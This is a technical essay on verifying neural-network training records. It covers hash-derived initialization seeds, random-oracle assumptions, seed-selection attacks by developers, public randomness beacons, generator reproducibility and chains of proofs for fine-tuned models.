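For the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, the inner hashes take up 1.6 megabytes. The outer hash condenses them and s_rand into 32 bytes, which determine all the starting weights and the position of every picture. The verifier can compute the seed from the hashes, without the pictures. Choi and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a tree that combines them in pairs until one remains. The prover could then show that a picture belongs to the dataset by revealing that picture and 16 hashes.

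The formula also forces the prover to fix every training example before it learns the starting weights. To design examples that push the weights in a particular direction, the prover has to know the weights at that point in training. Changing an example later would change the starting weights, so examples designed for the old ones would no longer fit.

### Recomputing the weights

The verifier hashes the reported dataset, computes the seed, runs the generator and compares the result with the starting weights in the transcript. If they don't match, it rejects the transcript.

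This check replaces the KS test. Honest weights pass it even if an unlucky draw gives one layer a KS p-value of 0.008. Rearranging the weights within a layer leaves the layer's p-value unchanged but makes them fail the check.

The comparison is only as strict as the rules for turning the generator's output into weights. These rules must set the spread of each layer's weights and any constants, such as zero biases. Choi and colleagues leave them to the training settings that the prover reports. A prover that could write its own rules could again choose the starting weights, so the verifier needs a public list of permitted schemes, as in Proof-of-Learning.

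The training algorithm's internal state must also start at a fixed value. Many algorithms keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum, which normally starts at zero. If the prover could choose another value, it could push the weights in a direction of its choosing during the first steps. Liu and Sharma's protocol records a hash of this state together with the starting weights, whereas the check Choi and colleagues describe covers only the weights.

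Checking the data order still takes a statistical test, because a checkpoint does not directly show which examples came just before it. The verifier samples examples that the seed assigns to a segment, measures how much the model's memorization of each increased during that segment, and counts how many of these increases exceed the median increase for the whole dataset. If the prover used an unrelated order, each example has an even chance of exceeding the median, and the probability that 65 or more out of 100 do is 0.2%. The test can place an example in a segment but not at an exact step, so the prover must save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

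### The random-oracle assumption

Choi and colleagues rule out clever ways for a prover to find seeds that suit it by treating H as a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives an independent random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. Nobody can predict an output without querying the oracle, so the only way to find two datasets with similar starting weights is trial and error.

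Real hash functions imitate this behaviour well. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, although the words differ by a single bit. Changing one bit of one training example likewise changes its hash, and therefore the seed. In the example layer of 10,000 weights, the new starting weights would be about 7.1 from the old ones, as far apart as two independent draws would be. If the new seed also reshuffled 50,000 pictures, on average only one would keep its place.

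But a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can study, so it cannot be a random oracle. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed in 1998 that some artificial schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the random oracle model is unachievable and leave finding a better foundation to future work.

The protocol requires that nobody can find a dataset that gives them useful starting weights except by trying many datasets. This is stronger than the standard guarantee that nobody can find two files with the same hash. A function that put 100 zeros in front of every SHA-256 hash would offer the standard guarantee too, although its output is plainly not random. The stronger property is plausible for SHA-256 with a good generator, since training a neural network has nothing to do with how the hash function works,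 but nobody has proved it.

### Why a random start should miss the target

Choi and colleagues sketch an informal argument that training a deep network from random starting weights almost never leads to a given target, unlike in linear regression, where training can reach the target even from far away. For a fixed sequence of training data and a fixed target A, they argue that the probability of a run ending within a distance r of A shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d, where d is the number of weights. If so, a prover would have to try an infeasible number of seeds.

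The argument relies on the fact that reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs. Suppose a run ends at weights W_f, and k of the reorderings of W_f are all more than 2r apart. Training is equally likely to end at each of these k reorderings, because the random draw is equally likely to produce any reordering of the starting weights, and reordering the starting weights reorders the final weights in the same way.

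At most one of them can be within r of the target. If B is within r of A, and C is another of the k finishes, then

‖A − C‖ ≥ ‖C − B‖ − ‖A − B‖ > 2r − r = r

So at most one in every k equally likely finishes is close enough, and the probability of hitting the target is at most 1/k.

Counting every possible reordering would overstate k, because swapping two units moves only those units' weights and may leave the network within 2r of where it was. But a great many reorderings are far apart. Suppose the example layer is a 100 × 100 matrix with one row per hidden unit. At most 100!/50! reorderings leave 50 or more units in place, so one can pick at least 50! reorderings, or about 10^64, any two of which differ in the position of more than half the units. If the finished rows are about as unrelated as random ones, these reorderings are at least 4 apart, and the probability of finishing within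 2 of the target is below 1 in 10^64.

### Where the premises fail

Choi and colleagues give two exceptions. One is the linear model, which has no hidden units to reorder. A seed offers no protection there, because a prover can adjust a false dataset until training on it produces approximately the right model from any starting weights.

The other exception is a two-layer network that learns to output 0 for every input and always ends with all its weights at 0. Reordering a list of zeros changes nothing, so k is 1. (Plain gradient descent does not necessarily go that far. Take the network a · r(bx), where r is the rectifier, and train it on x = 1 with the correct output 0, starting from a = 1 and b = 2. With small steps, a² and b² fall by the same amount, so training ends near a = 0 and b = 1.73. An ℓ2 penalty would bring b to 0 as well.)

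Milder versions of this problem are more likely in practice. If many units end up with weights near zero or nearly identical to one another's, fewer reorderings are far apart. Choi and colleagues leave open which conditions guarantee enough distant reorderings, but point out that anyone can reorder the units of a given finished model and measure the distances. A verifier could do this before relying on the argument.

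Choi and colleagues justify the equal probabilities with a premise that is wrong as stated, though easy to repair. They say that all common initialization schemes are radially symmetric, which means that the probability density depends only on the length of the weight vector, but many are not. For example, if two weights come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the pair (0.9, 0.9) is possible, but the pair (1.27, 0), which has about the same length, is not. Normal distributions also fail the condition if the layers have different spreads.

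The argument requires only permutation invariance: reordering the hidden units must not change the probability of a set of starting weights. Independent draws from one distribution per layer satisfy this, as do random orthogonal matrices and biases that all start at zero.

### When the prover also designs the data

The argument assumes a fixed sequence of training data, but a dishonest prover can design its false dataset with the target in mind. In their preprint, Choi and colleagues cover this case only with a separate assumption in a footnote. They say nobody knows how to construct examples that would produce a chosen gradient at all the weights that many possible runs might pass through. The conference version omits this footnote.

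Symmetry supports the assumption better than they claim. Suppose a batch of data produced the same gradient g at every possible set of weights. Reordering the hidden units reorders the gradient in the same way, so g would have to equal Pg for every reordering P. The batch would then push all the units of a layer in the same way, so it could not steer them towards a target in which they differ.

The argument extends to whole training runs if we count reorderings of the target instead of the finished weights. If k of these reorderings are more than 2r apart from each other, the regions within r of each one do not overlap. A run from a random start is equally likely to end in any of these regions, so it ends in the target's own region with a probability of at most 1/k. This holds for any data that the prover fixed before it knew the starting weights, including data designed for the target. If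 the prover makes q attempts, its total chance of reaching the target's region is at most q/k.

This reasoning applies only to training algorithms that treat all hidden units alike, as the common ones do. The seed formula leaves out the training settings, so the prover can change them after seeing the starting weights. With ordinary settings, this only gives the prover more attempts, but separate learning rates for individual weights would break the symmetry between units. The verifier should forbid such settings, and could also include the training settings in the hash with almost no extra work.

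The bound also applies only to training that the prover actually carried out. A prover that knows the starting weights can still report checkpoints with small errors toward the target, so the verifier needs a tight tolerance even when the starting weights are certified.

Finally, the bound assumes that the target's units have a fixed order. A developer that has not yet released its model could release whichever reordering best suits the starting weights, since all of them give the same outputs. Counting reorderings then provides no protection, and the protection depends on whether separately trained models differ in more than the order of their units, which is still unclear at ordinary widths. Reordering brings the target only slightly closer to the starting weights, however. In the example layer, choosing the best order for the 100 rows reduces the target's distance from a random start from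 7.8 to about 7.

### What the experiments and the 1.3% cover

Choi and colleagues did not test the initialization defence. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters to simulate provers that joined two training runs, invented checkpoints, or secretly added or left out data. In the experiment with joined runs, they assumed the prover had used a certified data order.

The weights either match or do not, so an experiment would add little to that comparison. It could test the premises of the hardness argument, for example by measuring the distances between reorderings of a trained GPT-2.

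Choi and colleagues estimate that verification takes 1.3% as much compute as training, a figure that comes from the memorization and data-order tests. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on four samples, each 1% the size of the segment's data. If computing a loss takes a third as much work as a training step on the same example, the total is 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or 1.3% of the training compute. Hashing the data and generating the weights add very little. The 8.8 billion tokens of the GPT-2 run would probably take minutes to hash on an ordinary processor.

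The estimate does not include re-execution. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating one adds 5.6% and brings the total to about 7%. A verifier that finds several suspicious segments, or also wants to check a random sample, has to repeat each of them.

### Seeds from a verifier or a public beacon

Alternatively, the verifier could draw the seed at random and send it to the prover before training, so the prover can't choose it. But if the prover receives the seed while it can still change its data, it can design the data around the known starting weights. The prover should therefore commit to the dataset first, by handing over a hash that it cannot later match to different data.

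In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) assign seeds to provers who earn rewards for training models on a blockchain. They suggest mixing the prover's identity into the seed so that one prover cannot present another's training record as its own. Assigned seeds only partly replace the tolerance of the original Proof-of-Learning, because they do not remove rounding differences between machines. Zhao, Chen and colleagues say that the seeds do replace it, but in a footnote they fall back on high precision and a very small tolerance. Their scheme aims to make cheating unprofitable for provers who want to save computation, so it protects less against a developer willing to pay extra to hide its data.

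A seed from the verifier also does little to convince outsiders, who cannot tell whether the verifier drew it at random or agreed on it with the prover. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) raises a similar objection to audits in which the auditor supplies the randomness.

A public randomness beacon avoids this by publishing fresh random numbers at regular intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that releases 512 random bits every minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025). *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* explains that the institute's project describes audits in which someone publishes a statement first, waits for a later beacon value, and hashes the two together to get the seed. The cryptographer Rivest proposed using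 the beacon instead of dice to seed election audits.

For a training run, the statement would contain hashes of the dataset and the settings. With Choi and colleagues' formula, a prover can privately compute the seeds for thousands of datasets. With a beacon, the prover has to publish a new commitment for every new seed, and the verifier can count the commitments.

The beacon's operator could cheat by choosing the numbers. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* recommends combining several sources with the XOR operation, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. The result is random as long as at least one source is random and no dishonest source can see the others' values before choosing its own.

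### Commitment without randomness

Committing to the starting weights before training is not enough by itself. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, has the developer put the starting weights, the hashes of the data and the training settings into a signed hash tree, so the developer can't change any of them later without the verifier noticing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly publishes a hash of the starting weights and a seed from which anyone can recompute the choice of batches.

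Liu and Sharma add a timestamp and a single-use number to the signed record that opens each run. The verifier registers one attempt per number and treats an abandoned run as a failure, so a prover cannot keep restarting unnoticed until the random checks miss its fraud.

None of these commitments shows that the starting weights were random. A developer that already has a target model can commit to weights near it as easily as to randomly drawn ones. Berghoff was mainly concerned with a different problem, attackers who insert harmful training data. The next table compares the four approaches, assuming the prover commits to its data before it receives a seed from the verifier or the beacon.

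| Approach | What the prover can still choose | Who can check that the start was random |
|---|---|---|
| Seed from the dataset | The dataset, its initial order and a 32-bit number, in private | Anyone with the hashes of the data |
| Seed from the verifier | The dataset, before it sees the seed | The verifier |
| Seed from a beacon | The dataset, with a public commitment for each attempt | Anyone who trusts the beacon |
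| Commitment to the weights only | The starting weights themselves | Nobody |

A beacon combined with a commitment leaves the prover the least freedom among the options that outsiders can check, but the prover has to register each run before it starts. A seed from the dataset needs no outside party before or during training, so a developer could prepare for an audit that nobody has yet requested. (A beacon could also supply starting weights for reinforcement learning, where the full dataset does not exist in advance.)

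### The same numbers on every machine

Recomputing the weights works only if the prover's and verifier's software turn the same seed into the same numbers, which common software often doesn't do. *Reproducibility, energy efficiency and performance of pseudorandom number generators in machine learning* (2024) found that the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, gives different numbers in C, Python and NumPy from the same seed. Philox, a newer generator, gives different numbers in NumPy and TensorFlow.

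One reason is that a generator's internal state can be much larger than its seed. The Mersenne Twister's state consists of 624 whole numbers and a position, and libraries can differ in how they fill it from a short seed. Copying the entire state solves the problem only for some libraries. In *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) gave implementations in four Python libraries the same state as the original algorithms. Several produced the same numbers as the originals, but PyTorch's version of Philox did not. According to *PyDPF* (2025), PyTorch also does not guarantee reproducible results across different hardware or software versions.

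A protocol therefore has to specify the generator, the seed, how the seed sets the generator's internal state, how the software converts the output into normally distributed numbers, and which number goes to which weight. It must also use the whole seed, because a function that kept only 32 bits would allow just 4.3 billion different sets of starting weights across all datasets.

Large models are easier to initialize with a counter-based generator, which computes the millionth number directly from the seed and the number 1,000,000. Each chip can then produce its own share of the weights, and the result does not depend on how the developer divided the model among chips. Philox works this way, but its designers gave up cryptographic strength for speed, and Choi and colleagues require a cryptographically secure generator. A developer can build a secure counter-based generator by encrypting successive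 counter values with the AES cipher.

Small rounding differences can remain, because converting uniform random numbers into normally distributed ones usually involves functions such as logarithms, whose last digits may vary between machines. The verifier can safely allow for these differences. If all 10,000 weights in the example layer were off by 0.0001, the start would move by only 0.01, while an unrelated start is 7.8 from the target. But if an honest developer used a different generator, their starting weights would be about 7.1 from the expected ones, and the verifier would reject them. The developer can avoid this by running the verifier's reference code before training begins, when fixing a mismatch requires only a new set of starting weights.

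## What can a developer still gain by trying many seeds?

A developer that must derive its starting weights from a seed can still try many seeds and report only the one it likes best. The formula of Choi and colleagues includes a 32-bit number, which allows 2^32 tries per dataset, and the developer can get more by editing the data. How much this helps depends on whether the developer wants starting weights close to a target model or a finished model with some preferred property.

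### Searching for a start near the target

The correlation between a random start and a fixed target with n weights is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by z standard deviations is roughly exp(−z²/2), which falls to 1/k at z = √(2 ln k). The best of k random starts therefore has a correlation of about

ρ_best ≈ √(2 ln k / n)

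This slightly overestimates the result. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for the starting weights and 0.06 for the target weights, the distance shrinks by about half of ρ.

| Seeds tried | Best correlation, 10,000 weights | Best correlation, 100 million weights | Reduction in distance, 100 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.02% |
| 2^32 | 0.07 | 0.0007 | 0.03% |
| 2^80 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.05% |

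In the example layer of 10,000 weights, trying all 2^32 seeds brings the start from 7.8 to about 7.55 from the target. The honest start in that example was 3.3 away, and the closest rearrangement 1.0. (Selecting for distance directly also favours starts that happen to be short, which adds about a sixth to the gain.)

Trying more seeds hardly helps, because the best correlation grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k, the number of seeds. Comparing 2^80 starts with a target of 100 million weights takes about 10^32 multiplications. A machine that performed 10^18 a second would need almost four million years, and the best start would have a correlation of only 0.001 with the target. A correlation of 0.1 would take about 10^217,000 seeds.

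These figures assume that one seed produces the whole model. If a model had 100 layers, each with a million weights and its own seed, the developer could search for each layer's seed separately and reach a correlation of 0.007, which is ten times as high but still small. There is no reason for a protocol to allow separate seeds.

Choosing one seed out of 2^32 gives the developer at most 32 bits of influence. This is negligible across 100 million weights, but it may be enough to control whether the finished model gives a particular answer, which is only one bit.

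### Searching for a preferred model

Suppose a share p of honest runs produces a model with some property. The chance that at least one of k independent runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a property appears in 1% of runs, a developer who tries 300 seeds has a 95% chance of getting it at least once. For a rare property that appears in a fraction p of runs, a developer needs about 3/p seeds for the same chance, so a one-in-a-million property takes about three million seeds.

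Each of these runs is genuine. The starting weights match the seed, the developer trained on the reported data, and re-execution confirms each segment. Checking the selected transcript more carefully will not reveal that the developer discarded 299 other runs.

Cost is the main obstacle. If one run costs $10 million, 300 runs cost $3 billion. But if the developer could recognize the property after 1% of training, it could stop 299 of the runs then and finish only one. The total cost would be that of about four full runs, or $40 million.

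Some properties can be measured even earlier, before training starts. The token preferences that Li and colleagues found in untrained GPT-2 models, for example, take almost no compute to search for. Other properties appear with little warning. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten Pythia models with different seeds at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned to do so, but at different times. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The attention patterns behind the skill, which determine what earlier text the model draws on, appeared at the same time, so monitoring them would not have given much warning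 either.

Developers commonly try many seeds when training small models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes doing this with probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. Each probe was trained with 100 seeds, and the version with the lowest validation loss was kept. This improved results only slightly, and the choice of architecture mattered more.

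### A valid proof for a selected seed

Cryptography does not stop the search by itself. A zero-knowledge proof of training convinces the verifier that a model came from a stated algorithm and a dataset to which the prover has committed, without revealing the data or the model. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that existing proofs let the prover pick the random seed. What the prover establishes is then only that

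model = Train(data, r) for some seed r

This is true of every model the prover trained. It can train with 1,000 seeds in private and prove only the run it prefers.

Tan and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. For each of five datasets, they trained a reference model and 1,000 others that differed only in their seed. They called a prediction confident if the reference model's probability was below 0.45 or above 0.55. At least one seed reversed the predicted class for 1.5% to 13.5% of the confident predictions, depending on the dataset, and for 43% to 49% of the rest.

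The 13.5% figure is the chance that a prover targeting one particular case, such as one person's loan application, could find a seed that changes the outcome. No single seed necessarily reversed that share of the predictions. The term "confident" is also used loosely here, since it includes a probability of 0.56.

The size of the effect depends on how completely the models were trained. Penalized logistic regression has a single best solution, so seeds can only matter if training stops short of it. In a separate experiment on one of the five datasets, Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models for the same number of epochs, and all of them ended within 0.00001 of the best solution, which is far too close to reverse a confident prediction. In the first experiment, seeds reversed 3.7% of confident predictions on this dataset, so those models must have stopped much further from the best solution.

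### Proving closeness to the best solution

Tan and colleagues therefore prove that the model is close to the best solution, whatever seed or route led there. Their method applies to convex losses, which have no separate valleys. Adding an ℓ2 penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to such a loss L makes the gradient grow by at least λ for each unit of distance from the minimum w*. The gradient is zero at w*, so

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

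With λ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.001, the model is at most 0.01 from the best solution. The prover shows in zero knowledge that this bound is below an agreed limit ε. The verifier does not need to know the best solution, the seed or the number of training steps.

The limit on distance also limits the prover's influence on predictions. If a prediction changes by at most K per unit of distance between weights, the trained model's prediction differs from the best model's by at most K · ε. For logistic regression on an input x, K is ‖x‖/4. An input with 44 standardized features typically has a length of about 6.6, so ε = 0.01 allows a change of at most 0.017, which cannot lower a probability of 0.60 below 0.58.

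In their full tests on the five datasets, Tan and colleagues proved upper bounds of 0.0073 to 0.0084 on the distance, and the proofs took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours. They also sampled 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the best solution. None reversed a confident prediction, although at least one reversed 10% to 16% of the close calls. A dishonest prover could instead move the weights, within that distance, in whichever direction changes the prediction most. The bound covers this case too, but it protects every confident prediction only for inputs shorter than 20. Most inputs in the five datasets were shorter than that.

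A prover can still search through seeds but gains very little. Tan and colleagues searched this way, training 1,000 models per dataset and proving the one with the smallest bound.

They acknowledge that their method cannot apply to deep networks, such as those covered by *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024). A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by ab and must learn to return 1 for an input of 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its gradient is zero at solutions such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but also at (0, 0), where the model wrongly returns 0. A small gradient therefore does not show which solution the prover reached, or whether it reached one at all.

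A penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) does not solve the problem. For any λ below 1, there are still two minima, at a = b = √(1 − λ) and a = b = −√(1 − λ). When λ is 1 or more, the only minimum is at (0, 0), where the model is useless.

A language model's developer can instead prove how well the model performs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses text sequences for a test, then proves the model's loss on those sequences. The developer cannot select a seed for its performance on sequences the developer has not seen, but can still select one for anything the auditor does not test.

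### How much language models vary with the seed

Separately trained language models give different outputs, unlike the two solutions in the small example, but their average scores can be very similar. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the starting weights and which examples went into each batch. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs whose loss suddenly spiked.

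Individual answers varied much more. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If models choose each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 means two models agree on 62.5% of the questions. A developer who wants a particular answer to one question may therefore need only a few runs, even if no seed noticeably improves the overall score.

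Results for larger models are mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, but a spread of 1.6 points on a grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences on several benchmarks between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the seeds changed only the starting weights and not the data order. Averaging over many tests probably hides some of the variation between seeds.

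Larger models trained from different seeds may become more alike as training continues. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew closer again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions varied more across seeds for rare words and content words than for frequent words and grammatical ones.

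The seed can also matter a good deal in later training, which takes less compute to repeat. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents developed further training for a 4-billion-parameter model. Most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but the largest were 5.6 in mathematics and 6.9 in programming. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error (±3.4 points) of its 1,000-question test. A developer would have to search again for each task, since *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that no seed, including the popular 42, was consistently better.

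If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 seeds is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer who keeps the best of 100 fine-tuning runs would gain 5 points over the average run. The three averages for the 3-billion-parameter model have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so keeping the best of 100 complete training runs would gain only about 0.6 points.

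Some of that gain may be luck on the test set. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much reporting only the best seed raises a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing from 10 seeds added 0.016 on average and choosing from 100 added 0.026, but the effect nearly disappeared for datasets of 5,000 examples. The selected models had scored well by chance on a small test and were no better than the rest.

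The seed can matter more when a model is barely large enough to learn a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen model with random weights 80 times. They continued training each version on a mixture that contained 10% multiple-choice questions. At 0.5 billion parameters, some models scored almost zero because they had not learned the answer format, while the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. At 1.5 billion parameters, all of them learned the format. Near such a threshold, a developer could use the seed to choose whether its model has the skill.

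### Limiting the number of tries

The most direct remedy is for the verifier or a public beacon to issue one seed per registered run, after the developer has committed to its data and settings. The developer may still use practice runs to choose data that make a property more likely, but it cannot use them to predict the next seed. The verifier can calculate how much selection was possible from the number of registered runs. A property that appears in 1% of runs has a 3% chance of appearing at least once in 3 registered runs, and a 95% chance in 300. Allowing fewer values for the 32-bit number in Choi and colleagues' formula would not have the same effect, because the developer could still edit its data in private.

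Honest developers also need to restart runs. Two of the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared had loss spikes, and a developer might reasonably abandon such a run. A limit of one attempt would penalize developers for bad luck, so it makes more sense to allow several attempts and require the developer to account for each.

Even with a single seed, a developer could still choose among different results, because rounding noise can make identical runs diverge almost as far as unrelated models. It could repeat a registered run several times and report the result it prefers, and every segment would pass re-execution. Exactly reproducible arithmetic would prevent this where it is practical. Otherwise, the developer could publish a hash of each checkpoint as training proceeds, so that it would have to choose between parallel copies of the run at each checkpoint, before it knew how they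 would finish.

A rule that developers must disclose all runs is harder to enforce. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which concerns selective explanations of a model's decisions, notes that reproducing the declared runs cannot show that there were no others. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard has the same limitation, because it contains only runs that developers chose to submit. Records of computer use might expose hundreds of hidden runs of a very large model, but a thousand logistic regressions would leave hardly any trace in them.

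For models that take little compute to train, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* recommends declaring a set of seeds in advance or combining results over several seeds. The verifier could also issue ten seeds and pick at random which of the ten resulting models the developer may use. A property that 1% of runs show would have a 1% chance of appearing in the chosen model, however many models the developer trained. Training would take ten times as much compute under this scheme.

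Some randomness has to stay secret from the verifier. Differentially private training adds random noise to the gradients so that the finished model reveals little about any single training example. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that selecting the seed by a rule that an adversary could replicate breaks the privacy guarantee, because it makes the noise easier to predict. Generating the noise from a seed that the verifier can recompute would have the same effect, so the developer should use that seed for the starting weights and generate the noise separately.

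## What if training does not begin from random weights?

Most models do not begin from random weights, according to Jia and colleagues. Developers often take weights that already work well on one dataset and continue training them on another. This is called a warm start, while training from random weights is a cold start. A hospital might take a network that recognizes everyday objects and train it on X-rays, or a company might fine-tune a published language model on its own documents.

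A seed cannot produce weights that have already been trained, and the KS test would normally reject them, because even a few training steps change their distribution. Requiring fresh random weights would therefore ban much ordinary practice.

### The chain of trust

Jia and colleagues instead require a developer who starts from trained weights W₀ to cite a previously published proof that ends in W₀. If that proof also began from trained weights, it needs an earlier proof, and so on until the chain reaches a model trained from random weights. The verifier keeps a record of the proofs it has accepted, so it can look up a model it has already verified instead of checking it again.

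Each proof must start from exactly the previous proof's final weights, which the verifier can check by comparing hashes. The verifier does not need to allow for small differences, because the developer only copies the weights from one proof to the next. If it did allow them, a developer could move the weights slightly towards a target each time without reporting any training.

An honest chain passes only if every proof in it passes. If the model has its own proof P and a chain of earlier proofs P⁰ to P^R, Jia and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

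Pr(chain passes) = Pr(P passes) · Pr(P⁰ passes) · … · Pr(P^R passes)

If a chain has five honest proofs that each pass 95% of the time, the whole chain passes 77% of the time (0.95⁵), assuming the proofs fail independently. For the chain to pass 95% of the time, each proof would have to pass about 99% of the time. If honest proofs tend to fail for a common reason, such as a tolerance that is too tight for the verifier's hardware, the chain's chance of passing is between 77% and 95%. If the verifier has already accepted the first four proofs, a new model built on them has a 95% chance of passing, because only its own proof remains to be checked.

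Extra links do not make fraud easier to catch. If the verifier detects a false proof 90% of the time, a developer that falsifies one proof out of five still escapes detection 10% of the time. Because the verifier looks up the earlier result, its mistake carries over to every later model that builds on the false proof. It therefore makes sense to check a widely used base model more thoroughly than one nobody builds on.

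A regulator that wants to know what a model was trained on needs the datasets from every stage of its training. If a company fine-tunes a base model on 10,000 harmless documents, the record of that fine-tuning does not show that the model was never trained on forbidden texts. The base model's training record could show this, but it often belongs to another company, which may not want to release it.

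### When the first proof is missing

If nobody can prove where the base model came from, a developer can train privately on forbidden data, present the result as its base model, and report only the short run that follows. If the private run took 100,000 steps and the reported run takes 1,000, the verifier can re-execute every reported step without finding an error and still have checked only about 1% of the training.

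In an ownership dispute, only the real owner can produce the missing record. A regulator usually has no rival claimant who could provide it.

The base model's publication date can partly make up for a missing proof of how it was trained. If an unrelated organization published the weights before the developer's project began, the developer cannot have shaped them to suit a later target. But the date does not show what data the base model was trained on, and the developer can still lie about the later training. A model fine-tuned on forbidden data usually remains close to its base model, so the developer can report the true starting weights but false training data.

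The defences that work for random starts are weaker here. The argument that a random start almost never leads to a given target relies on the random order of the hidden units, but a fine-tuned model normally inherits its base model's order. The developer also knows the starting weights before it chooses the data. It can still derive a seed from the data to shuffle the examples, but shuffling achieves little in a short run. If the weights move so little that the gradients hardly change, plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate η ends at about

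W_T ≈ W₀ − η · Σ gradient_i(W₀)

where gradient_i is the gradient for batch i. The sum is the same in any order. Short fine-tuning runs therefore depend more heavily on accurate re-execution and a tight tolerance.

Chang and colleagues set the same two requirements in their 2025 scheme for ownership disputes: random starting weights must pass the KS test, and already trained ones need an honest training record. They exclude any other start from their analysis as a weak attack that existing checks can detect, so all the forged records in their tests have honest starts.

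Their verifier does not need the training data. It constructs a small set of artificial images that would lead the reported algorithm through checkpoints similar to those in the record, trains three new networks on these images, and measures their accuracy on real images. Checkpoints from honest training should yield more useful images. Chang and colleagues compared one honest record with seven forgeries for each of six combinations of network and dataset. With the largest sets of artificial images, the honest record always gave the highest accuracy, 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With smaller sets, a forgery sometimes scored higher. For a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.54 with 100 images and 1.19 with 500.

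These results do not cover initialization attacks. The scheme also picks the best record from several claimants, but a regulator may have only one record and no honest one to compare it with.

### Starts built from other models

The algorithm of Jia and colleagues accepts one earlier proof, but developers also combine several models or alter one before they continue training. The chain of trust can cover these cases if the verifier has a proof for every source model and repeats the combining or altering step itself. The developer should have few free choices in that step, since each choice gives the developer some control over the starting weights.

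Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example as αA + (1 − α)B, so the merged model has a family tree instead of a single chain of ancestors. If two parents each have a history of five proofs and share no ancestors, and each proof passes 95% of the time, all ten proofs pass with probability 60%. If the parents share their first three ancestors, only seven proofs are distinct, and the probability is 70%.

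A single coefficient α gives the developer little control, because it can only move the starting point along the line between A and B. A separate coefficient for every weight would let the developer match the target exactly wherever the target's value lies between those of A and B. This would be true of about a third of the weights if the three models were unrelated and had similarly distributed weights. The verifier should therefore limit the number of coefficients.

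Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. The verifier can repeat the pruning if the developer follows a fixed rule, such as removing the smallest half. But a developer who may pick the weights freely makes one yes-or-no choice per weight. That is 10,000 bits of choice in the example layer, compared with the 32-bit number in the seed formula of Choi and colleagues.

A developer enlarges a model by copying its trained weights into a bigger network and filling in the rest. The verifier can compare the copied weights with the original and recompute the new ones from a seed. Some enlargements leave the model's outputs unchanged. For instance, a hidden unit that contributes 3·r(2x), where r is the rectifier, can become two units that each contribute 1.5·r(2x). These two units would receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the developer has to add small random differences, which should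 also come from the seed.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. A student that starts from seeded random weights needs no proof of earlier training. The teacher's training still needs a proof because the teacher produced the student's training data, and the experiments on subliminal learning show that such data can pass on traits without visible signs. If the student also copies some of the teacher's layers, the verifier has to compare those layers with the teacher's.

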